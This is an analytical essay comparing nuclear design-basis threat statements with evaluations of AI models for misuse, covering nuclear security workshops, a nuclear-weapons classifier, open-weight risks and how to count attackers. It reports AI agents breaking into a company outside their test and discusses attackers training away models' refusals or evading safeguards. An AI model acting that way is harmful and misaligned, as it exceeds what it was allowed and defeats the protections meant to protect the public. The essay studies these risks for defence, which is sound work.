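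A developer could try the blind comparison suggested for Arvenia at little expense by asking two or three outside biologists or security specialists which people might misuse the next model and which step would stop them. If the specialists named an obstacle that the developer's tests did not cover, the developer would know what to test next. The experiments on intelligence analysts give no assurance that the specialists would be right, so the developer would do well to record their answers and compare them later with the misuse it finds.

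## Does AI change the attacker that nuclear sites must plan for?

Someone planning to steal from or sabotage a nuclear site could ask an AI model for help. In 2025 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training organisation, worked with the Frontier Model Forum to find out how much help a model could give. They brought together nuclear security experts and AI developers, who had previously had little contact with each other.

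### The 2025 workshops

The two communities met online in July and October, and the organisers consulted other experts separately. On 2 December the VCDNP and the Frontier Model Forum held a half-day meeting, followed by a panel with speakers from the Forum, the IAEA, Interpol and the Austrian Institute of Technology.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) lists the three questions that the participants discussed: which abilities of AI models would most help a thief or saboteur; what a risk assessment for nuclear sites needs that one for other infrastructure does not; and which safeguards would work best and who could put them in place. The project covered only the theft of Category I material and sabotage with severe consequences, and left out weaknesses in the AI systems that plants use.

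The Forum funded the project, and its members sell the kind of model under discussion. By December, Kara was also working for the Forum as an AI safety manager. Lackner is a former nuclear security officer at the IAEA. They say that the views in their report are their own.

They divide an attack into three phases, which are target selection, planning (including acquiring the necessary skills), and execution. The participants generally agreed that AI models would help most in the first two phases, which depend on gathering and interpreting information. The nuclear industry publishes an unusual amount of information, far more than most attackers could make sense of unaided. Execution at the most dangerous sites usually requires somebody to get inside, which a model cannot do.

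Some of the experts disagreed about how much of this was new, because older software can also sift large amounts of data quickly. If attackers could already do this, the latest models would provide little uplift. Lackner and Kara leave the question open, and the workshops collected opinions, not experimental results. An experiment could settle it by giving two groups of planners the same invented site, such as the IAEA project's Lone Pine, and letting only one group use a new model.

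The finding about execution may already be out of date for cyber attacks. Lackner and Kara mentioned that models that can write software could support an attack. But the experts met before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and before OpenAI judged that one of its models had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks.

### Why access to material is the main obstacle

Lackner and Kara think terrorists are unlikely to be able to build a modern nuclear weapon, but they accept that a group might build a crude device using information that is already public. Such a group lacks the nuclear material, which states keep behind walls and armed guards. Learning more physics from an AI model would not remove that obstacle.

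This makes it hard to test a model for nuclear risk. The Frontier Model Forum reports that knowledge that is dangerous on its own is harder to identify in the nuclear field than in biology, because the danger also depends on how well a site is protected. It therefore suggests that stress-testing and strengthening sites may be more useful than focusing on what models can do. Stronger sites also help against attackers whatever tools they use. If AI doubled the number of attempted thefts, halving the share that succeed would keep the number of successful thefts the same.

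Saboteurs also need access to a plant's critical systems. The argument is weakest for insiders, who already have it. In *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington, notes that insiders took part in nearly every documented theft or sabotage whose details are known. An insider already knows much of what a model could tell an outsider about the site. An outsider might find a model more useful for deceiving or recruiting staff, which the Forum lists among its three main concerns.

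### What would change in a threat statement

A DBT describes what attackers can do and leaves out how they learned to do it, so officials could allow for AI without adding a row to the IAEA's table. In Arvenia's DBT, the militia already has an insider who passes on information, and the engineers assume that attackers will find the weakest path. An AI model that helped the militia study the reactor would mostly give it knowledge that the DBT already assumes, so P_E would stay at 0.72.

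The real danger could still increase. Suppose another site has four paths, and its guards would stop 72% of attacks on the weakest path and 92% on each of the others. Attackers who pick a path at random would succeed 13% of the time, while those who find the weakest path would succeed 28% of the time. The engineers had already calculated the risk as 28% because they assumed perfect planning. That assumption provided a safety margin against real attackers, which a better planning tool would remove.

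Differences between sites would also matter more. Lackner and Kara expect models to help attackers choose a suitably weak target, but engineers calculate P_E for one site at a time. A government whose ten sites all meet their own requirements could still need to worry about the weakest one.

Arvenia's officials would also have to reconsider their decision not to combine the militia's gunmen with the smuggling ring's malicious software, which they made partly because the militia is poor. If a cheap model could write such software, lack of money would no longer rule out the combination. The militia still could not afford the ring's bribes, so the officials would not have to merge the two attackers completely.

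The IAEA's rule on credible but undemonstrated capabilities allows analysts to consider AI assistance before any AI-assisted attack has occurred. But AI models can change considerably between DBT reviews, and few people understand both nuclear security and AI well enough to judge what is credible. Lackner and Kara therefore recommend regular informal meetings between nuclear experts and AI developers, with a rule against attributing remarks to speakers.

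NTI proposes changes to the IAEA's higher-level recommendations, which are due for revision in 2029. Under these changes, states would analyse threats continuously, tell operators promptly about changes in the threat and monitor the operators' responses. NTI also wants IAEA guides to set a minimum threat for power plants and Category I material that includes "plausible but not yet demonstrated capabilities and tactics". It names AI as one of the technologies that have changed the threat. NTI's paper draws on earlier work by Lackner, so its agreement with the VCDNP report is not fully independent.

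### Who should act

Lackner and Kara conclude that AI developers and the nuclear industry share responsibility, but that it will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear industry. Developers can stop their models from reconstructing sensitive details about a site, but they cannot foresee every misuse, because sites vary widely and keep their defences secret. Attackers can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and some developers may never add safeguards.

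This conclusion suits the companies behind the Forum. But the point about open-weight models holds regardless of who paid for the research, because a site has to rely on its own defences if attackers can download a capable model and remove its safeguards. Safeguards on the most capable models could still give sites time to prepare, if open models lag behind. The Forum is more cautious than the report it funded, and considers it uncertain which industry is best placed to add further protection.

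Lackner and Kara also object to a "static, checklist approach" because models change too quickly for it to work. They want the nuclear industry to manage its data more carefully and to analyse safety, physical security and computer security as one system. They also recommend stronger cyber defences, closer checks on suppliers, and training to help staff resist more convincing deception.

This objection applies most strongly to prescriptive regulation. If a new tool made thieves more capable, Arvenia's forty hospitals could not tell that their list of locks and alarms was out of date, so the regulator would have to notice the change for all of them. In the United States, the NRC (2026) presented its June security proposal as a move from prescriptive requirements to a performance-based framework. That would give plants more freedom to adapt, but they would adapt to new attackers only if the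 DBT included those attackers.

Another possible response is to publish less about nuclear sites. Lackner and Kara suggest that governments may need to discuss how to balance security and openness. Secrecy has drawbacks, as the dispute over aircraft showed, and publishing less now would not remove documents that people have already copied.

### Have regulators changed their threat statements?

Neither the IAEA nor any nuclear regulator appears to have announced a change to a threat statement because of AI. The US NRC could make such a change in the secret part of its DBT without the public knowing.

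The NRC and the industry are discussing the DBT in private. On 28 October 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute sent the NRC its recommendations for revising the DBT. *Summary of February 05, 2026, Closed Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* (Simonian, 2026) records a three-hour meeting about them, which several power companies attended. The recommendations and the account of the discussion are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI came up. In July an entry for *Closed Meeting with Cleared Stakeholders to Discuss the Design-Basis Threat* (NRC, 2026) was added to the agency's public library, but it gives only a title.

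Lyman argues that the NRC is moving in the wrong direction. He says it has cut the resources for some routine physical and computer security inspections by more than half, while drones and cyber attacks strengthened by AI are increasing the threat. He gives no example of attackers using AI against a plant, but plants' recent record still makes the cuts to computer security inspections hard to justify, since most of the problems inspectors found in 2025 concerned computer security.

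Britain's nuclear regulator hosts a forecast for 2026 to 2028 by the security company Dragos on its website. A separate section deals mainly with the risks of adopting AI. Dragos expects that attackers will use new technology to improve existing methods and that disrupting industrial equipment will become easier. Officials could use such a forecast when they next revise a threat statement, but it doesn't itself require operators to defend against anyone new.

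The IAEA is working on AI without redefining the attacker. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* describes a research project on protecting the AI systems that sites use. The IAEA has also circulated a draft revision of its information security guide. According to *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, the draft puts less emphasis on containing information and more on ensuring that important functions can rely on it, partly so that sites can adopt AI safely. This could help against falsified data, but it may do less about the workshops' main concern, which was how much attackers could learn from accurate information that is already public.

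### Developers' work with the US government

AI companies working on this problem have focused mainly on nuclear weapons knowledge. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff tested whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal sensitive information, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

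After a year of tests, the partners built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Axios noted in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) that it is difficult to tell a researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb. The NNSA also had to protect its secrets, and Anthropic its customers' data. So, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could legally share, Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, and the two tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. This is one answer to the Forum's complaint that developers lack classified information, although Anthropic, like an Arvenian hospital, cannot tell what its list omits.

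The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas real conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag about 95 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones in every 100,000. In use, it did flag some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, but a second system that reviews flagged conversations together identified them as harmless.

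Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, considers the classifier security theatre. She argues that a model that never had access to nuclear secrets cannot reveal any, according to the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*. Her objection is good if the danger lies in the secrets themselves, but weaker if a model can combine public facts into something more useful, as the workshop participants feared. The classifier could also miss someone who plans to steal material but never mentions a weapon, because it looks for conversations about developing weapons.

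Other cooperation aims to help defenders. OpenAI agreed to provide models to scientists at the US national laboratories, including for a programme on securing nuclear materials and weapons, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. The Frontier Model Forum is developing shared threat models and tests for its members. It will publish the results only after expert review, because publication could help attackers, according to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*.

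All this work is voluntary, and an unrelated dispute can disrupt it. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology in a dispute over military use of Claude (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Anthropic can run the classifier without the government's help, but it would need the NNSA to add warning signs based on new classified information.

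## Where does the comparison fail for a general-purpose technology?

A DBT describes one attacker so that engineers can work out how much defence one target needs. A capability evaluation starts from a tool and assesses how it changes what many attackers could do to many targets. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers check whether a model has any of a set of capabilities specified in advance. The results don't show who will use a capability, how many of them there are or what they will attack.

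At a reactor, one description can stand for many attackers because defences that stop the strongest credible attacker will usually stop weaker ones too. If Arvenia's guards can beat 15 gunmen, they can beat five. An assessment of an AI model can't rely on the strongest attacker in this way, because the model may add nothing to what an expert can do and a great deal to what a student can do, or the reverse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates AI's effect on nine kinds of cyber attack and finds no consistent tendency for it to help weak attackers more than strong ones.

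### Ten attackers and one test

Suppose ten people in Arvenia want to carry out the same attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year. A new model raises that chance to 1%. The expected number of successes rises from 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, or from one a century to one a decade. A developer who tests the model on one typical member of the group will almost certainly see him fail both with and without it, and so miss the tenfold increase in expected successes.

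Even if 60 such people try the task with the model, there is a 55% chance that none succeeds. The developer would need more than 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 0.1% and 1%.

A reactor operator has less reason to worry about this, because ten groups are unlikely to attack the same reactor in one year. Attackers on nuclear sites also tend to improve separately. If two army engineers join Arvenia's militia, the smuggling ring does not become more capable. A new AI model, however, can reach all ten would-be attackers on the same day.

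Whether the many weak attackers matter more than the few strong ones depends partly on how long the attack is. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps, with a few powerful actors and a great many weak ones. When the chain is long, the likely culprit is a powerful actor, although weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly overtake. An invented case shows why. One strong attacker has a 90% chance of completing each step, and 1,000 weak attackers each have a 30% chance:

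| Steps in the attack | Expected successes by the strong attacker | Expected successes by the 1,000 weak attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.006 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 8.1 |

If an AI model reliably carries out four of the ten steps for anyone who asks, attackers need to complete only the other six themselves, and the weak attackers become the greater danger. An official who had written a threat statement around the strong attacker would then have described the wrong one, even though the statement was reasonable when it was written.

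### Targets that nobody has listed

Engineers at a nuclear plant can list what a saboteur would have to destroy, because the plant has a fixed number of pumps, cables and power supplies. They may miss a target set, but they can look for it in the plant's drawings. An AI developer has no equivalent document in which to look for the ways a general-purpose model could be misused.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, tried to build such a list for cyber attacks. They started with 560 combinations of attacker type, target type and attack method. They kept a small number that had happened often or seemed plausible, dropping, for example, amateur hackers who attack well-guarded defence systems, and then added a few novel features. This process produced nine models of cyber attack, and in seven of them the AI systems of the time increased the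 estimated risk.

The selection is sensible, but it relies heavily on past attacks, and a new tool may make other combinations practical. To check its numbers, the team gave one outside expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which it had secretly falsified, and he objected to all three. This kind of review can catch a wrong number, but it doesn't show whether a whole kind of attack is missing.

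According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), it is extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important kinds of attack or fail to draw out everything a model can do. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test they were taking.

### Nobody owns the whole defence

Arvenia's operator can find the critical detection point, the last place where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond, because it controls the sensors, doors and guards and can time all three.

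With a general-purpose model, a man might ask for help with malicious software in March and use the software in June against a hospital in another country. The developer might notice his requests in March, the hospital might notice the intrusion in June, and the police might be able to arrest him in between. But the developer doesn't know when he will attack, the hospital has never heard of him, and neither may tell the police about him. No one has the figures to calculate the last moment at which somebody could stop him. The developer can close his account, but that helps only if he still needs the model.

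*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes replacing the race against the guards with a comparison between the hours a novice would spend getting round a model's safeguards and the hours the model's answers would then save. If the answers save 200 hours of work on a weapon and evading the safeguards takes 150, the attacker gains 50 hours, but if evading them takes 250, he would finish sooner without the model. The developer combines this comparison with experts' estimates of how many people attempt the attack each year and how long they persist to calculate a yearly risk.

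In this calculation, safeguards act like a vault door by delaying the attacker. The calculation also includes the number of attempts, which a test of one attacker leaves out. But it assumes that number is fixed, so it misses people who try because the model is available.

The developer's result also depends on barriers that other people maintain. If a model can design a harmful virus, suppliers who check every order for synthetic DNA may still stop the attacker. CSIS reports that an update to US guidance on these checks was due in August 2025 and was still unfinished a year later. A developer could test its model accurately and still misjudge the danger because a supplier had stopped checking orders.

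Defenders can use an AI model too, whereas a DBT can treat the militia's explosives as a gain only for the militia. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. If a developer withholds a model that is good at finding software flaws, the people who repair those flaws can't use it either. A test of what attackers gain therefore measures only part of what matters in deciding whether to release the model.

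### Harms with no decisive step

Nuclear theft and sabotage each have a moment at which the attackers have succeeded, and the guards must act before it. Some harms from AI have no such moment. If a model let 50,000 fraudsters each steal an extra $1,000 a year, the losses would total $50 million a year. But officials using the IAEA's method would exclude each fraud at the first stage, where they ask which acts would have unacceptable consequences.

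Other harms have no attacker. Raman and colleagues include large-scale discrimination by automated systems and long-term economic disruption among the risks that could become intolerable. They argue that developers neglect these risks by concentrating on catastrophic misuse. A better description of the adversary won't help when a bank's lending software treats some applicants unfairly without anyone intending it. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers diffuse effects such as labour market disruption. The nuclear precedent has little to offer for harms of this kind, and governments would do better to measure the damage as it builds up, as they do with unemployment or road deaths.

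### Weights that nobody can recall

When inspectors find a weakness at a nuclear power plant, the operator can post extra guards. The developer of a closed model can similarly change its filters or close accounts, but a developer that has published a model's weights can do neither. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) points out that users can copy and modify such a model where its developer can't see them, and can train away its refusals to help with an attack.

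An assessment of open weights has to allow for every method that people will discover for as long as anyone keeps a copy, whereas a DBT needs to be right only until the next review. The owner of a nuclear site can also add thicker walls later, though at greater cost.

Testers usually have an advantage over attackers because they can retrain the model and switch off its refusals. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* suggests that this advantage might make up for some of the gaps in a test, as long as nobody steals the weights. Publishing the weights also removes the advantage, because every attacker then has the same access as the testers.

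Supporters of open models answer that wide access lets more people find and repair weaknesses. This is a benefit in computer security, though Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers would gain more in the short term. Zhang also cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, but the gap has been much smaller on some tests. In August 2025, OpenAI published an open model that scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge in biology.

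If that lag holds, a capability that closed developers restrict today will be freely available before a nuclear regulator following the IAEA's timetable finishes its next review.

### Models that change faster than the reviews

According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. If that length doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in 12 months and about 23-fold in 18, the shortest and longest intervals the IAEA suggests between DBT reviews. At that rate, it would exceed a 25% margin, like the three extra fighters in Arvenia's DBT, in less than six weeks.

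The length of task a model can complete is a rough guide to danger, since doubling it does not double the user's chance of success. Developers also test each important new model without waiting for a fixed date. The harder problem is that defences outside the company change at their usual speed. A hospital may keep the same computers for ten years and can't replace them each time a developer finds that attackers have a better tool.

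Preparing early for AI capabilities is also hard. Arvenia can build a wall against a future militia because its engineers know how explosives affect concrete. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that setting capability thresholds for present and near-future models is feasible, but that it is difficult to foresee which safeguards will suit far greater capabilities.

### Do ladders and gates repair the gap?

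Carter Musheno's CSIS metaphor of ladders and gates allows for varied attackers, because each starts with a different ladder of skills and resources, to which AI adds rungs. The height of a gate represents how hard a harmful outcome is for a particular actor to reach, not how much harm it would do.

Musheno asks evaluators to measure six things: the outcome and its threshold; the actor and what that actor already has; the obstacle the model weakens; the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or required skill; the human work and physical limits that remain; and whether the same capability helps defenders. He recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without the model.

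This improves on a test of one attacker because it would detect a model that doesn't help novices but provides the last step a state needs. It also requires the evaluator to record the barriers that other people maintain and the benefit to defenders, which a test score leaves out.

The ladder doesn't count people, however. In the example of the ten attackers, each one's chance of failing is 99.9% before the model arrives and 99% afterwards, so all ten are below the gate both times. Musheno's definition of a significantly dangerous capability mentions expanding the number of people who can cause the harm, but his list of measurements doesn't include how many people are on each ladder or how many of them would climb it.

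The omission could lead an evaluator to rank two models wrongly. Suppose the gate is at the tenth rung. One model lifts two states from the ninth rung to the tenth. Another lifts 100,000 science graduates from the sixth rung to the ninth. Only the first model gets anyone to the gate, so it looks more dangerous. But if one graduate in 10,000 can climb the last rung without the model, by luck or by hiring help, the second model has created ten new people who can do the harm. To compare the models, the evaluator would need to know how likely the states and the graduates are to use what they have gained.

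The comparison also assumes that someone has already chosen which outcomes to guard against. An evaluator who never thought of an outcome will not measure how close anyone is to causing it.

### The charge of borrowed words

Heidy Khlaaf, who called Anthropic's nuclear classifier security theatre, makes a broader criticism with Myers West in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that the companies adopt the terms of safety engineering but drop what made its methods rigorous.

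A safety case is traditionally an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a defined environment. It has to meet a limit set beforehand by a decision about how much risk society will accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework has developers derive the safety target from the safety case itself, which lets them set the standard their own system must meet. They make a similar point about red-teaming. In computer security, it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. In AI, it has come to mean searching a model for harmful answers, which doesn't test detection or response.

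Khlaaf and Myers West's strongest argument is that nobody can assess the "general" safety of an AI model, because safety depends on where and how people use it. Similarly, aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and there is no standard test for vehicles in general.

They also want numbers, and cite an engineering scale under which a safety function at the strictest level may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed, and one at the loosest level at most once in ten. AI companies mostly define their thresholds with words such as "significantly". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one of Anthropic's capability thresholds at the time, the one for AI research, was defined in numbers, and that the company had not explained how it would make the measurement.

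Much of the paper is about armed forces that use AI to choose targets or analyse intelligence. The main question there is whether the system works reliably, which a test of whether a model could help a terrorist isn't designed to measure. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that systematic safety thinking can improve capability evaluations, so their argument doesn't rule out borrowing if companies do it properly.

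Numerical standards also suit reactor accidents better than attacks. Nobody derived the figure of 15 gunmen in Arvenia's DBT from an accepted level of risk, and the NRC's "high assurance" is not a number. A company that copied nuclear security faithfully would have many verbal standards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives a practical reason for setting limits on capability: a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it creates.

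The complaint about who decides is harder to answer. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis in the nuclear industry and held that in a democracy technical experts should estimate risks and society's representatives should decide which to accept. American nuclear security roughly follows this principle, since Congress, the public and a court all had a say in the DBT, even though its details stayed secret. AI developers choose the attacker, the threshold and the test themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to settle how much risk is acceptable, and they admit that this could take decades. Models change in months, so somebody has to use provisional limits until then, but a government could set those too.

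### A family of threat statements

If nobody can assess a model's safety in general, one remedy is to assess it one sector at a time. Governments already do something similar when they write a representative threat statement for forty hospitals with radioactive sources. For AI, the people responsible for hospitals, banks and electricity networks could each describe the attackers they worry about and a typical organisation's protection. The developer would then test the model against each description. In their safety case for cyber attacks, Goemans and colleagues already describe several ways harm could occur and derive separate test tasks from them.

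In Arvenia, the hospitals might describe a criminal who wants a ransom within weeks, while the electricity network's operator might describe a state-backed team prepared to wait for years. A model could pass the test for the network and fail the one for hospitals, so the government would know whom to warn. People who know the targets would again choose them, and the hospitals could say whether the protection assumed in their test was realistic.

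The gaps would lie between the sectors. If hospitals and banks all use the same payroll software, an attack on the company that makes it could harm them all, but might not appear in any sector's statement. Somebody would also have to write a statement for shared suppliers.

Separate authors would also need a common way to describe attackers. Zhang proposes six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Equipment has four levels and the others have five, which allows 12,500 combinations. Most will never matter, but a simple scale from weak to strong would hide some that do. A small group of extremists, for example, might have little money or equipment but know the subject well and be willing to work for months.

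Zhang's survey of twelve companies' safety policies in April 2026 shows the need. Magic, a developer of coding models, described its attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining either, and four described no attacker for weapons or cyber attacks. Major developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek had mostly published nothing of the kind, although they are the ones who can't correct a mistake after release. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also finds that industry thresholds often don't specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model.

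Zhang wants developers to record the attacker's profile before a test begins, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Two companies could still choose different attackers, but readers would see that the results were not comparable. The six attributes leave out motive and the number of people who fit each profile, so the table doesn't solve the problem of the ten attackers.

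### Counting the attackers

To solve that problem, an analyst has to sample across the population of possible attackers and weight each group properly. Murray and colleagues do this by multiplying their estimates of attackers, attempts, success and damage. Experts give a range for each estimate, and a computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges to show how uncertain the result is.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did this for one danger, a person or very small group that starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. He assumed that a future model could coach people in laboratory work, so that an extra 10% of science graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza, and could also help them plan an attack. He divided the possible attackers into three groups. The last two rows below come from multiplying his central estimates:

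| | Doctorates in laboratory biology | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus without the model | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make it with the model | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a year, without the model | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a year, with the model | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
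| **Share of capable people who try, without the model** | **53%** | **35%** | **12%** |
| **Share of capable people who try, with the model** | **9%** | **69%** | **21%** |

The largest group's chance of being able to make the virus rises from 0.1% to 1%, as in the example of the ten attackers, and a test on a few dozen of its members would probably not detect the increase. In the table, the model also changes the typical attacker, so an evaluator who had to pick one person to worry about should pick one of the graduates instead of a biologist with a doctorate.

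Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody took further precautions. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five accomplished forecasters) gave median estimates of 0.1% before the rise and 0.6% after it. Righetti's own range for the higher figure is very wide, from 0.15% to 13%.

The weakest numbers are those for intention, which no laboratory can measure. Righetti assumes that graduates and others become twice as likely to try once the AI model exists. If their willingness stayed the same, the expected number of attempts by capable people with the AI model would be about 45% lower. The American bioterrorism assessment of 2006 had the same difficulty, but Righetti's calculation has only six parameters, so a critic can at least see which number to dispute and recalculate the answer.

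Even a careful count of one kind of attacker can draw attention away from others. Rebecca Hersman, who once led the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, Sandberg's co-author, complain that the field focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a virus. The blogger almauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes their warning that states and terrorist groups therefore get dangerously little scrutiny. Righetti excludes state programmes from his estimate and says they need separate analysis.

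### When one attacker is enough

A single reference attacker is still informative when one obstacle stops nearly everyone. Sandberg and Nelson found that if the steps of an attack differ in difficulty, the hardest step is the main limit on who succeeds. Suppose a novice has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps and a 1% chance of completing the fifth, so the overall chance of success is 0.66%. A model that made the four easier steps certain would raise the overall chance only to 1%, while one that raised the chance on the hardest step to 10% would raise it to 6.6%.

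The developer can therefore learn most of what matters by testing that one step on one kind of person. The test also needs fewer participants, because a rise in success rate from 1% to 10% on the hard step is much easier to detect than a rise from 0.66% to 6.6% over a whole attack that takes months to attempt. For a nuclear bomb, the hard step is getting the fissile material, which a model cannot supply. In biology, the hard step for novices may be practical laboratory skill.

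Cyber attacks fit this approach less well. In the nine models, AI increased the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage they did, and none of the four accounted for most of the change. Even where one obstacle does dominate, the developer has to keep checking that it is still there. If a commercial laboratory did the difficult work for any paying customer, the obstacle would disappear for every novice, but novices would still fail the developer's test because it measured only their own skill.
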